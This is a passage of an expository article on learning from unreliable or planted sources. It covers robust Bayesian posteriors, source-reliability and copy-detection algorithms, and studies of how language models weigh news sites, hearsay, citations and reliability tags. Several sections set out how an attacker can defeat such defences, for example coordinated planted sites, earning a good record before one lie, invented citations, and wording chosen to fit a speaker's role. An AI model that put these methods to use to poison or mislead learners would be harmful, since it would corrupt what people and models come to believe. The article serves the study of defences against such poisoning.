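score = p(x)ᵝ ÷ β − [sum of p(y)¹⁺ᵝ over every possible record y] ÷ (1 + β)

and the posterior is proportional to the prior times the exponential of the total score. As β approaches 0, this approaches Bayes' rule. For larger β, improbable records count for less. Unlike the log of p(x), p(x)ᵝ has a lower limit, zero, so no single record can eliminate a theory. With β at 0.5, a record that a theory declares impossible divides its odds by at most about 7.

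This change fixes one of the worst failures of elimination by likelihood. In the earlier example of a coin with tails on both sides, one typing error in a thousand flips made an ordinary Bayesian learner certain that the coin was fair. With β at 0.5, the same thousand records favour the theory that the coin never lands heads by more than 10¹⁶⁸ to 1. Similarly, a learner could keep believing a law of physics after reading a few documents about perpetual-motion machines.

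The *γ-divergence* gives a similar score, which compares the average of p(x)ᵞ over the records with the sum of p(y)¹⁺ᵞ as a ratio. Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, explain that multiplying all of a theory's probabilities by a constant leaves such a score unchanged. The learner therefore doesn't need to know what fraction of the records is honest, but it can't estimate that fraction either. Their method, Hölder–Bayes, keeps the constant and estimates the contamination rate together with the theory. It then flags that share of the records, choosing the ones that fit the theory worst.

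Marusic and colleagues measure this kind of protection by a *posterior breakdown point*, the fraction of records that an attacker must replace to move the posterior arbitrarily far. If the prior is uninformative, the breakdown point is one half for convex losses that grow at most linearly far from the centre. Below that point the damage is limited, but the posterior can still be badly wrong well below it, as the median can. If the loss levels off completely, an attacker cannot break the posterior even by replacing every record. Marusic and colleagues consider this undesirable, and it suggests that such a posterior would also ignore a large body of good evidence.

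### Why plausible falsehoods get through

Fujisawa and colleagues tested these methods on points scattered around one centre, with up to 40% of the data drawn from a second cluster about seven standard deviations away. Hölder–Bayes and the γ-divergence posterior stayed close to the true centre at every contamination rate. Ordinary Bayes and a Student-t likelihood became much less accurate at the higher rates. In a second test, the false records raised the outcome the learner was predicting by six standard deviations. At 40% contamination, the typical error on clean data was 2.60 for ordinary Bayes and 2.32 for Student-t, but close to 1, the level of unavoidable noise, for the two robust methods. Hölder–Bayes estimated the contamination rate at 0.399 on average.

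The false records in these tests were numerous and all erred in the same direction, so a robust posterior can sometimes withstand coherent error. These errors were easy to discount because they were extremely improbable under the true theory. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining bias is small when the *tail overlap*, the average of p(x)ᵞ over the false records, is small. The overlap is almost zero for a distant cluster of false records.

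In the compound example, the true theory gives a planted report of "toxic" and an honest mistake the same probability, 0.2. With γ at 0.5, the overlap, which is an average over planted reports, is 0.45, while the same average over honest reports is only 0.80. Applied to the 500 reports, the formulas behind Hölder–Bayes favour "toxic" and estimate a contamination rate of about 16%, but the compound is harmless and the true rate is 40%.

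The β-divergence does no better, and on these records it is just another form of tempering. Each theory gives every report a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, so β changes only the factor each report contributes, from 4 to about 2.4 when β is 0.5 and 1.8 when β is 1.

| Method | 30 honest reports: odds on "harmless" | 50 mixed reports: odds on "toxic" | 500 mixed reports | 5,000 mixed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
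| Bayes' rule | 7×10¹⁰ | 16 | 10¹² | 10¹²⁰ |
| Tempering, η = 0.1 | 12 | 1.3 | 16 | 10¹² |
| Coarsening, α = 50 | 6 million | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Coarsening, α = 4 | 19 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| β-divergence, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 6 | 59 million | 5×10⁷⁷ |
| β-divergence, β = 1 | 49,000 | 3.3 | 160,000 | 10⁵² |

The mixed corpora are 40% planted, which is above the limit for identifying the truth from the reports alone, so entries in the last three columns could have favoured "harmless" only by luck. A method can still keep the odds near even there, but of these methods only coarsening does so as the corpus grows.

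Discounting outliers can also work against the truth. When most records on a question repeat a falsehood, a theory that strongly predicts the falsehood gives the accurate records a low probability, so the learner discounts them. In 1955, a count of 46 human chromosomes was an outlier after three decades of papers reporting 48.

### Recent tests, and language models

Recent work has made robust posteriors more practical, but the test data are still very different from a poisoned corpus. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) tested another robust posterior on regression problems with extreme outliers. On clean data, the robust posterior's error measure was 0.07, slightly worse than the near-zero value for ordinary Bayes. With 10% contamination, it rose to 0.14, while that of ordinary Bayes rose to over 2.

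Fujisawa and colleagues also tested Hölder–Bayes on three public datasets after shifting about 20% of the training outcomes by roughly six standard deviations. Average prediction errors were at least about 40% lower than with ordinary Bayes on all three. On a robot-arm dataset, the method flagged 99.6% of the altered records, and 97.4% of the records it flagged had been altered. On California house prices, the improvement varied so much between random splits of the data that the average is hard to trust.

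The theorems of Fujisawa and colleagues allow for any distribution of false records, but their experiments used false records drawn from simple random processes, not ones chosen to look plausible or tailored to the method. The theorems also assume that records are independent, so the guarantees do not cover a corpus full of copied documents. Fujisawa and colleagues leave dependent records to future work.

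Researchers have apparently not yet tried these posteriors on large language models. The closest method that Fujisawa and colleagues cite is a 2025 method for training models on human feedback, which uses the same kind of divergence but produces a single estimate rather than a posterior. One practical obstacle is that the β-divergence score includes a sum over every possible record. Nobody can compute that sum over all possible documents, but a model could compute it over its vocabulary, one token at a time.

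A token-by-token score would discount surprising words, but a false document can consist entirely of unsurprising ones. The twenty planted reports on the compound could use the same phrasing as the honest reports and differ only in their conclusion. The score might discount them less than it would discount an honest report by a chemist with an unusual prose style.

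## Inferring which sources are reliable

The robust methods use only each record's content, so they cannot distinguish a planted report of "toxic" from an honest mistake. A learner can often do better by also considering where its reports come from. In the compound example, the learner assumed a *source reliability* of 0.8 for every laboratory, meaning each laboratory's claim had a 0.8 probability of being true. It could instead infer reliability, which may differ between sources and topics, together with the facts.

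### A witness who may be guessing

In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a minimal model of an unfamiliar witness, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) set out in *Formal models of source reliability*. A reliable witness always reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with a fixed probability a, whether or not the claim is true. The learner starts with a prior probability h that the claim is true and r that the witness is reliable.

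If the witness asserts the claim, there are three possible explanations:

- The claim is true and the witness is reliable: h × r
- The claim is true and the witness guessed: h × (1 − r) × a
- The claim is false and the witness guessed: (1 − h) × (1 − r) × a

The posterior probability of the claim is the sum of the first two lines divided by the sum of all three. The posterior probability that the witness is reliable is the first line divided by the same total.

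Suppose r and a are both 0.5. If the learner considered the claim 90% probable, the report raises that to 96% and raises the witness's reliability from 50% to 64%. If the learner considered the claim only 1% probable, the report raises that to 3% but lowers the witness's reliability to 2%. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a social media user who sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that vaccines cause autism. The post gives her some reason both to believe the claim and to distrust the acquaintance.

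Repetition can make a source look reliable. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that several positive results from one instrument sometimes support a hypothesis more strongly than the same number from independent instruments. In the model above, suppose each instrument has only a 10% chance of being reliable, and unreliable ones give random results. Ten positive results from ten instruments multiply the odds on the hypothesis by about 7. Ten from a single instrument multiply them by about 115, because an instrument that gives random results would hardly ever give ten positive results.

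This depends on unreliable instruments giving varied results. If a faulty instrument always gives a positive result, a is 1, and any number of positive results from it multiplies the odds by only 1.11. A propaganda site is more like this stuck instrument, so a learner that models unreliable sources as coin tosses will mistake the site's consistency for accuracy.

### When the data are too good

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed telepathy experiments in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his book *Probability Theory*. The parapsychologist S. G. Soal had reported that Gloria Stewart correctly identified 9,410 hidden cards in 37,100 attempts. Chance would give one success in five, or 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Her score was 25.8 standard deviations higher, which favours a success rate of 25.4% over pure chance by about 10¹³⁶ to 1.

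Jaynes put his prior for telepathy at about 10⁻¹⁰, which such evidence would easily overcome if chance and telepathy were the only possibilities. But a reader has only a report of the experiment, which could have arisen in other ways. The experimenters might have made recording errors or left out Stewart's bad days. She might have used a small mirror, or someone might have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and supposes that they could produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy could.

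Suppose these explanations have a combined prior of one in a thousand. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 against chance raises the probability of deception to about 50% and that of telepathy to about 5×10⁻⁸. Evidence of 10¹³⁶ to 1 makes deception almost certain and leaves telepathy at about 10⁻⁷. The evidence multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, but deception has a much higher prior, so it gains nearly all the probability that chance loses. Better scores cannot change this, because they do not help distinguish telepathy from deception. Jaynes notes that later investigations of Soal's work also pointed to deception.

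The same reasoning can lead people to reject true reports. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine. When Jaynes and a colleague reported a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, readers at first thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that the claim was true. They changed their minds after the two distributed free programs that anyone could test on their own data.

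### Twenty linked sites

The learner in the compound example went wrong because it had no equivalent of Jaynes's deception theories. Suppose it now discovers that the twenty sites behind the planted reports have one owner. It does not know that their reports are false. It gives a probability of 1% to the sites being a single campaign, which would push "toxic" or "harmless" with equal probability whatever the truth is. Otherwise it assumes that they are independent and right 80% of the time, like the other thirty. All twenty report "toxic", which has probability

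0.99 × 0.8²⁰ + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0164 if the compound is toxic

0.99 × 0.2²⁰ + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0050 if it is harmless

The twenty reports together therefore multiply the odds on "toxic" by only 3.3. The thirty honest reports gave odds of 7×10¹⁰ to 1 for "harmless", and dividing by 3.3 leaves about 2×10¹⁰ to 1. The learner also becomes almost certain that the twenty sites are a campaign, because twenty independent laboratories would almost never all wrongly report that a harmless compound is toxic.

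Adding more linked sites would not help the attacker, because perfect agreement among so many sources suggests a common origin. With 200 linked sites, the factor would be almost exactly 1.

The result is much weaker if the learner does not know which sites are linked. Suppose it still gives a campaign a 1% prior and knows that one would involve exactly twenty of the fifty sites, but considers every set of twenty equally likely. There are 4.7×10¹³ such sets. In 230,230 of them, all twenty sites reported "toxic". Removing those twenty leaves 24 reports of "harmless" and 6 of "toxic", as one would expect if the compound is harmless. In another 10,626 sets, all twenty sites reported "harmless". Removing those twenty leaves 4 reports of "harmless" and 26 of "toxic", which fits a toxic compound well.

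Adding up all the possibilities gives odds of only about 1.3 to 1 for "harmless". The learner is more than 99% sure that there is a campaign but has little idea which side is running it. As with the contamination models, the counts alone cannot settle the question when 40% of the reports are planted. The learner needed the information about ownership to identify the planted reports.

Knowing who has a motive to run a campaign also helps. If the learner knew that only a competitor had such a motive, it could infer that any campaign would push "toxic". The odds for "harmless" would then be about 290 to 1, even if the learner didn't know which sites were linked.

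### Reliability from many questions

Sources usually make claims about more than one thing, so a learner can use their other answers to judge how reliable they are. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often the people who fill in patients' records make mistakes when nobody knows the correct entries. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the facts and estimating the error rates:

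1. Choose a provisional answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each source's answers with the provisional ones to estimate its error rates.
3. Use Bayes' rule and these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three laboratories call a compound toxic and two call it harmless, so the majority vote is "toxic". But in step 2, the estimated accuracy across all the compounds they have tested is 90% for each of the two and only 60% for each of the three. Each of the two then multiplies the odds on "harmless" by 9, and each of the three divides them by 1.5. The resulting odds are 9² ÷ 1.5³, or 24 to 1, for "harmless". In the next round, this compound counts mostly as a mistake by the three laboratories, which lowers their estimated reliability further.

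The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can identify a laboratory that often misses toxic compounds but rarely raises a false alarm. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

It may seem surprising that sources can reveal their own reliability when nobody knows any of the answers. For yes-or-no questions, the information comes from how often they agree. Let w be twice a source's reliability minus 1, so that a source that guesses has w = 0 and a perfect one has w = 1. If two sources make independent errors, then

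2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = w₁ × w₂

Suppose laboratories A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives w² = 0.64 for A, so its w is 0.8 and its reliability is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

The calculation assumes that sources answer independently given the truth, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies as the key assumption in Dawid and Skene's model. Copying violates this assumption. Suppose A and B are copies of one source that is right 60% of the time, while C is independent and right 90% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 58% of questions. The formula then gives A and B a reliability of 100% and C a reliability of 58%. A learner that infers reliability this way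 would treat the copies as always right and give little weight to the best source.

### Detecting copies

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) addressed this problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data* by looking for mistakes that sources share. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake independently.

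In their test on real data, Dong and colleagues initially assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the source it copies. Under these assumptions, each correct answer that two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by only 1.2, while each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400 and each disagreement divides them by 5.

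To detect copying, a learner needs to know which answers are wrong, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both in alternating rounds, as Dawid and Skene did with facts and error rates. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copy from the third and add some mistakes, so a simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

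The algorithm first assigns a high probability of copying to sources that share many answers, including 0.87 for the first two sources. Once it has provisional answers, it lowers that figure to 0.18 because the two share only correct ones. The last three sources share wrong answers, so the algorithm still treats them as probable copiers. Discounting their copied votes corrects two of the three mistakes. Also weighting sources by estimated accuracy corrects the third. The first source's estimated accuracy rises from 0.52 to 0.97 over eleven rounds.

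The algorithm has to account for copying from the start. Otherwise, a much-copied source would win the first vote, and its errors would count as correct answers. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple majority vote.

The real data came from 877 online bookshops that listed the authors of 1,263 books. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 books:

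| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Detecting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, and counting similar answers as partial support | 89% |

The bookshops that others copied most were not especially reliable. Ten bookshops were each probably copied by more than ten others, and a majority vote among those ten was right on only 58% of the books.

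Copying is harder to detect on yes-or-no questions because there is only one possible wrong answer. The same formula then gives a factor of about 4 for each shared mistake instead of 400. To link the twenty planted sites from their reports alone, a learner would need more distinctive errors, such as the same misspelt chemical name or the same impossible melting point. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is useful evidence of copying because two authors would hardly ever invent it independently.

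### The mirror image

Even if no source copies another, agreement alone does not show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. The calculation for laboratory A gave w² = 0.64, so w could be 0.8 or −0.8, and A's reliability could be 90% or 10%. The 10% figure is possible only if B and C are also wrong as often as they first seemed to be right.

This ambiguity affects every method that relies only on what sources report. For yes-or-no questions, any theory about the facts and the sources' reliability has a counterpart that reverses every fact and replaces each source's reliability p with 1 − p. Suppose that, under the first theory, a compound is toxic and a source that called it toxic has reliability 0.9, so the report had probability 0.9. Under the counterpart, the compound is harmless and the source's reliability is 0.1, so the source wrongly calls it toxic with probability 0.9.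 The same is true of every other report, so the two theories have the same likelihood, and more reports of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

A source that always lies is as informative as one that never does, as long as the learner knows which it is. Bovens and Hartmann make this point in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, noting that the learner can believe the opposite of what a known liar reports. The mirror image is a problem because the learner does not know whether the source lies.

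Researchers usually rule out the mirror image by assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common choices: every source is right at least half the time, the sources are right at least half the time on average, or one particular source is. *Snorkel* (2017), which combines many rough rules for labelling data, uses the second to limit the average error rate to at most

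exp[−2np²(q − ½)²]

where n is the number of sources, p is the probability that a source answers a given question, and q is their average accuracy, which must exceed one half. With 100 sources that answer every question and are right 70% of the time on average, the limit is 0.03%. At an average of 55%, it is 61%, which is of no practical use.

Assuming that sources are right on average is reasonable for ordinary facts, since few people would bother to consult sources that are usually wrong. The assumption is least safe on topics where many sources commonly make the same error. If most sources on a topic repeat a falsehood, a learner that makes this assumption will accept the falsehood and conclude that the accurate minority is unreliable.

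An anchor, a question whose answer is known independently, can show whether sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose the reports of ten sources fit two versions of the facts. Each source is right 90% of the time in the first version and 10% of the time in the second. If a direct measurement then settles one of the questions, and nine of the ten sources answered it correctly, that result favours the first version by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. One anchor can provide such strong evidence because the reports have already narrowed the possibilities to two. Untrusted records can help a learner that has a few verified records in the same way. But the sources must be as reliable on the anchored question as on the others.

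### Spending a good reputation

A strategic source can build a good record by answering truthfully whenever it expects someone to check, and then lie about the one thing it cares about.

Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior on a source's reliability, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the source then answers k of n anchored questions correctly, the learner's estimate of its reliability becomes (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 correct answers out of 20, this is 21/22, or about 0.95. The learner will then multiply the odds of the source's next claim by 21, even if that claim is a lie. Two honest reports from laboratories that are right 80% of the time would together multiply the odds by only 16.

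If all twenty planted sites build up such a record before reporting that the compound is toxic, their reports multiply the odds on "toxic" by 21²⁰. Each honest laboratory's report still changes the odds by only a factor of 4, so the learner ends with odds of about 4×10¹⁵ to 1 for the falsehood, compared with 16 to 1 without anchors. The anchors have made the learner more confident in the wrong answer because it assumed that a source is equally reliable on every question.

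A learner that considers strategic sources can become suspicious of a laboratory with a perfect record. Suppose the learner knows that honest laboratories are right 80% of the time, and assigns a 1% prior probability that a laboratory is a strategist, which answers every checkable question correctly but always calls one particular compound toxic. An honest laboratory has only a 1.2% chance of answering 20 out of 20 checkable questions correctly, while a strategist is certain to do so. A perfect record therefore raises the probability that the laboratory is a strategist from 1% to 47%, and its report that the compound is toxic multiplies the odds of toxicity by only about 1.6. If the learner knew less precisely how accurate honest laboratories are, it would have less reason for suspicion, because some of them might really be that good.

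Dong and colleagues tested their copy detector against similar attackers in a simulation with 25 other sources. A thousand falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not make the algorithm accept one lie, because it detected the copying. But four falsifiers were enough if their leader was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its answers. Such a group needed more than 700 members to make the algorithm accept five lies, so a good reputation is most useful to someone who needs to deceive the learner only once.

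Choosing anchors unpredictably makes this strategy riskier. If someone will later verify a random tenth of all claims, and the sources cannot tell which, each lie has a 10% chance of exposure. Random checks cannot cover claims that nobody can verify, and a strategic source would prefer to lie about those. The surest defence is an anchor for the disputed claim itself, such as a new test of the compound, because the learner does not need to extrapolate from the source's record on other questions.

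### Judging sources by present beliefs

Many claims have no anchors. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, contrast *outcome-based* trust, where a learner compares a source's past claims with what turned out to be true, with *belief-based* trust, where it compares them with what it currently believes. Under the second strategy, if someone tells you that the Earth is flat, you become very slightly more inclined to believe it and noticeably less inclined to trust them.

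People seem to infer which sources are reliable without thinking about it. In an experiment in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants' ratings of a source's second claim depended on how expected its first claim had been.

A learner that judges sources by its own beliefs can come to trust a liar more than an honest source. The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in which a learner holds a probability distribution over a source's reliability, from always wrong to always right, and updates both its belief and its trust after each report. Suppose the learner gives a true claim a 50% probability and starts with an average trust of 67% in each source, using one of the distributions that Merdes and colleagues tested. A consistent liar then denies the claim three times. The learner's belief in the claim falls to 33%, then 20%, then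 10%. Its trust in the liar rises to 75%, because the second and third lies agree with what the first led it to believe. If a new, honest source then asserts the claim, the learner's trust in that source falls from 67% to 54%.

This is partly due to a shortcut. The learner treats its updated belief and trust as independent, although both came from the same reports, so it counts some of the evidence twice. An exact Bayesian learner considers all the reports together from the original priors, and after three lies its belief in the truth is 20% instead of 10%. But it is eventually deceived too, and after ten lies its belief in the truth is about 8%. If a liar never contradicts himself, his reports contain no evidence that he is lying, so how the learner interprets them depends on its initial trust.

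Merdes and colleagues simulated learners that received ten reports from one source, whose true reliability ranged from 0 to 100%. Learners that adjusted their trust were hardly more accurate than ones that kept it fixed at 66%. Neither kind coped with a systematic liar, even when the model allowed for one. Giving the learners accurate background knowledge of how often such claims are true helped Olsson's learner recognise some liars. But when such claims were almost always true or almost always false, the learners virtually ignored the reports in favour of this knowledge.

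Hahn and colleagues extended the simulation to networks of 30 to 90 people who received evidence from the world and could pass on their conclusions. Everyone started undecided and wanted only to be accurate. Belief-based trust again did little for accuracy, but it left some people more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and others more than 99.9% sure that it was false. This split occurred even when people never communicated, but in that case it never occurred with fixed trust. Communication made the split more common, especially in larger networks. Once two people distrust each other's sources, the same report can move them in opposite directions.

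## How language models weigh their sources in practice

The algorithms for inferring reliability use a table of sources and their claims, but a chatbot that searches the web has no such table. When it reads a page, the weight it gives to the page's origin depends mainly on what it learned in training.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured this weight for 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial they asked a question with a numerical answer, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, and recorded the model's reply. They then told the model a named news site's answer and asked again. The site's answer was either the true value or that value multiplied by a third, a half, two or three.

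The 132 news sites ranged from reliable to unreliable and from obscure to popular. Reliability scores combined several existing ratings of news sites, and popularity scores came from a ranking based on web links. The researchers assigned claims to sites without regard to reliability, so a reliable site was as likely to be wrong as an unreliable one.

A learner that trusted reliable sites more would change its answer more in response to them. The rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability would be 0 if the learner ignored reliability and 1 if more reliable sites always produced larger changes. Across all the models, it was 0.03. The correlation with popularity was about twice as large, at 0.07, but both were close to 0. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

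These correlations probably understate the effect, because the size of a change also depends on the question and on how far the claim lies from the model's first answer. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two sites that made the same claim about the same question. Counting ties as half, each model moved further for the more reliable site in only 51 or 52% of these pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so an unreliable site moved the models nearly as much as a reliable one.

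Newer and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.06 with reliability, and the later GPT-5 had 0.03. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones in two of four comparisons and no better in the other two. Most newer and larger models were better at another task, changing their answers more when a claim was closer to the truth than their first answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, whereas judging a news site requires knowledge of that site. GPT-5 was the newest model they tested, so later models may differ.

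### Judging a source and using the judgement

A model might misjudge which sites are reliable, or it might judge them well but not use those judgements in its answers. To tell these failures apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to change their answers more for more reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ratings, so they were fairly accurate. The changes in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the published ratings.

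Both failures contribute. The correlation across a chain of two imperfect links is roughly the product of the links' correlations, here 0.19, and the measured value was even lower. The figure of 0.46 may also overstate how much the models used their ratings. They saw the claim before they rated the site, so a model that found the claim implausible might have both rated the site low and kept its own answer for that reason.

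The second failure also occurs when the prompt contains everything the model needs. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gave models the past records of two sources. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99 to 100% of the time, but swapping the two records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were about as good at identifying the better source relied on it much more.

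Some models respond strongly when the prompt states a source's accuracy as a percentage. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and varied its stated accuracy from 20% to 90%. The share of cases in which the source misled the model rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model responded much less to the stated accuracy. Web pages rarely come with such a figure, and a dishonest page could invent one.

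Prompts can help a little. Asking for a reliability rating first raised the correlation with published reliability from 0.03 to 0.089. Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating and the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence also made them more sensitive to reliability, but they changed their answers too much and more often gave up correct ones. Telling models to check first whether their original answer was right made them more likely to keep a correct answer.

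### Hearsay

Ignoring reliability might have been reasonable, because the prompt gave a site's answer without showing the page, and a cautious reader might discount any such report, regardless of the site. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this explanation by telling two models that they had searched the web and verified the site's answer, or by presenting the answer as a search result. The correlation with reliability stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, no higher than before.

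Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, directly measured how much models discount a report. Jhang used short everyday scenarios in which a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if a new sentence mentions a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang presented each new sentence either as something the model had learned or after the words "Someone said that", then asked the model how probable the conclusion was.

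The study covered 15 configurations, each a combination of a model and a way of running it. Sentences presented as fact moved the probability by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points in the expected direction. The hearsay wording reduced this movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, or between about a tenth and just over a third. More reasoning made no difference in the one model that Jhang tested at two levels of effort.

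Nobody knows the right discount for these scenarios, because the dataset records only which way each sentence should move the probability. An anonymous remark about a festival is usually true, so a small discount may be reasonable. But in seven configurations for which Jhang reports the figures, the hearsay wording also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often. For the small model OLMo-2, such reversals rose from 16% to 22% of cases. A Bayesian learner that trusted the speaker less would change its probability less, but it would reverse direction only if it thought the speaker was usually wrong.

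### How far a good record extends

A strategic source gains more from a good record when a model extends the trust it earned to other subjects. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far six models do this with a story about a village where two people forecast the river level each week. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each model then judged explanations of local events, each endorsed by one of the two forecasters. Some explanations were natural, such as goat pens causing a fever, and others were spiritual, such as burial-ground spirits causing a fever.

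The formula used earlier for a source with k correct answers out of n gives the better forecaster a reliability of 19/22, or 86%, and the other 50%. A learner using it would therefore be 36 percentage points more confident in the better forecaster's answer to a new yes-or-no question. Among the models, this gap ranged from 16 to 41 points. In five of the six models, the gap was still 18 to 30 points for natural explanations, but −0.1 to 5.8 points for spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama 3.3, hardly applied the forecasters' track records to anything other than river forecasts.

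The models gave spiritual explanations a probability of 7% or less when nobody endorsed them, so the weaker forecaster's endorsement could lower that probability only slightly, while the better forecaster's could raise it substantially. If the models fully applied the forecaster's record, an endorsement at 86% reliability would raise a 5% probability to 25%. Guan also told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting probabilities to between 26% and 63%. Four of the five models that had shown a gap between natural and spiritual explanations still showed one.

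Trusting a source only on its own subject is a sensible defence against strategic sources. But these models separated natural claims from spiritual ones, regardless of whether the source's record covered them. Five models trusted the better river forecaster much more about what causes fevers, although forecasting rivers well doesn't show any knowledge of fevers. A strategic source could therefore earn trust with accurate forecasts and then mislead the models about an unrelated natural subject.

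Guan's other two studies compared models with people. In one, people rated obscure New Age statements 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale when they came from a scientist instead of a spiritual leader. The models rated them higher from the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 settings, but mostly switched to the scientist when Guan rewrote the statements as equally meaningless ones in the vocabulary of physics. In the other study, a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". People's confidence fell in both scientific and religious beliefs, but when models played those same people, it fell almost only in the scientific ones. How well a speaker's role fits the wording and subject of a claim seems to affect models more than people, and someone writing planted documents can control that fit.

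### Citations

A citation is another sign of reliability that anyone can add to a text. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or invented citations to true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, giving 220,564 prompts. They tested three small models on the full set and four others on about 15,000 prompts each. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate, by 3.2 to 22.3 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

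In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, invented citations increased errors on true claims and reduced errors on false ones by 6.5 to 13.9 points, as would happen if a citation made these models more inclined to doubt any claim. Khurana and colleagues describe the effect of invented citations as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority, but a model that deferred to a citation should accept a true claim more readily. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, so doubt alone cannot explain their results.

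The prestige of the cited journal made no clear difference to error rates, which varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between four levels of prestige, in no consistent order. Someone who invents a citation therefore gains little by choosing a famous journal. Some of the effects may come from the method, because another language model graded the answers and could not check whether a cited work existed. The largest effects were also in general knowledge, where even the "real" citations were to papers on unrelated subjects.

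### Tags that mark reliable text

In all these experiments the evidence was in the prompt. Training might also teach a model to learn more from some documents than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) demonstrated this in a small artificial setting.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with the first tag agreed with the answers, so the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". When a definition with the second tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone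 else.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, again with one of the tags. All were accurate, so a model that ignored the tags would answer questions about both sets of aliases equally well. The trained model did better on the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later documents. The effect was small but appeared across several model families, and in Pythia models it became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

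The tag could even outweigh the evidence. In one version, each tag was right about a definition's accuracy 95% of the time. The model then absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen questions and answers that showed which definitions were true. The strategic source has the same advantage, but here the model learned to trust the tag during training.

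Some of the results remain unexplained. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on aliases defined with a tag it had never seen than on those defined with the reliable tag. They suspect that the first stage leaves the model in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions, but they could not establish why. They also used only toy datasets, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

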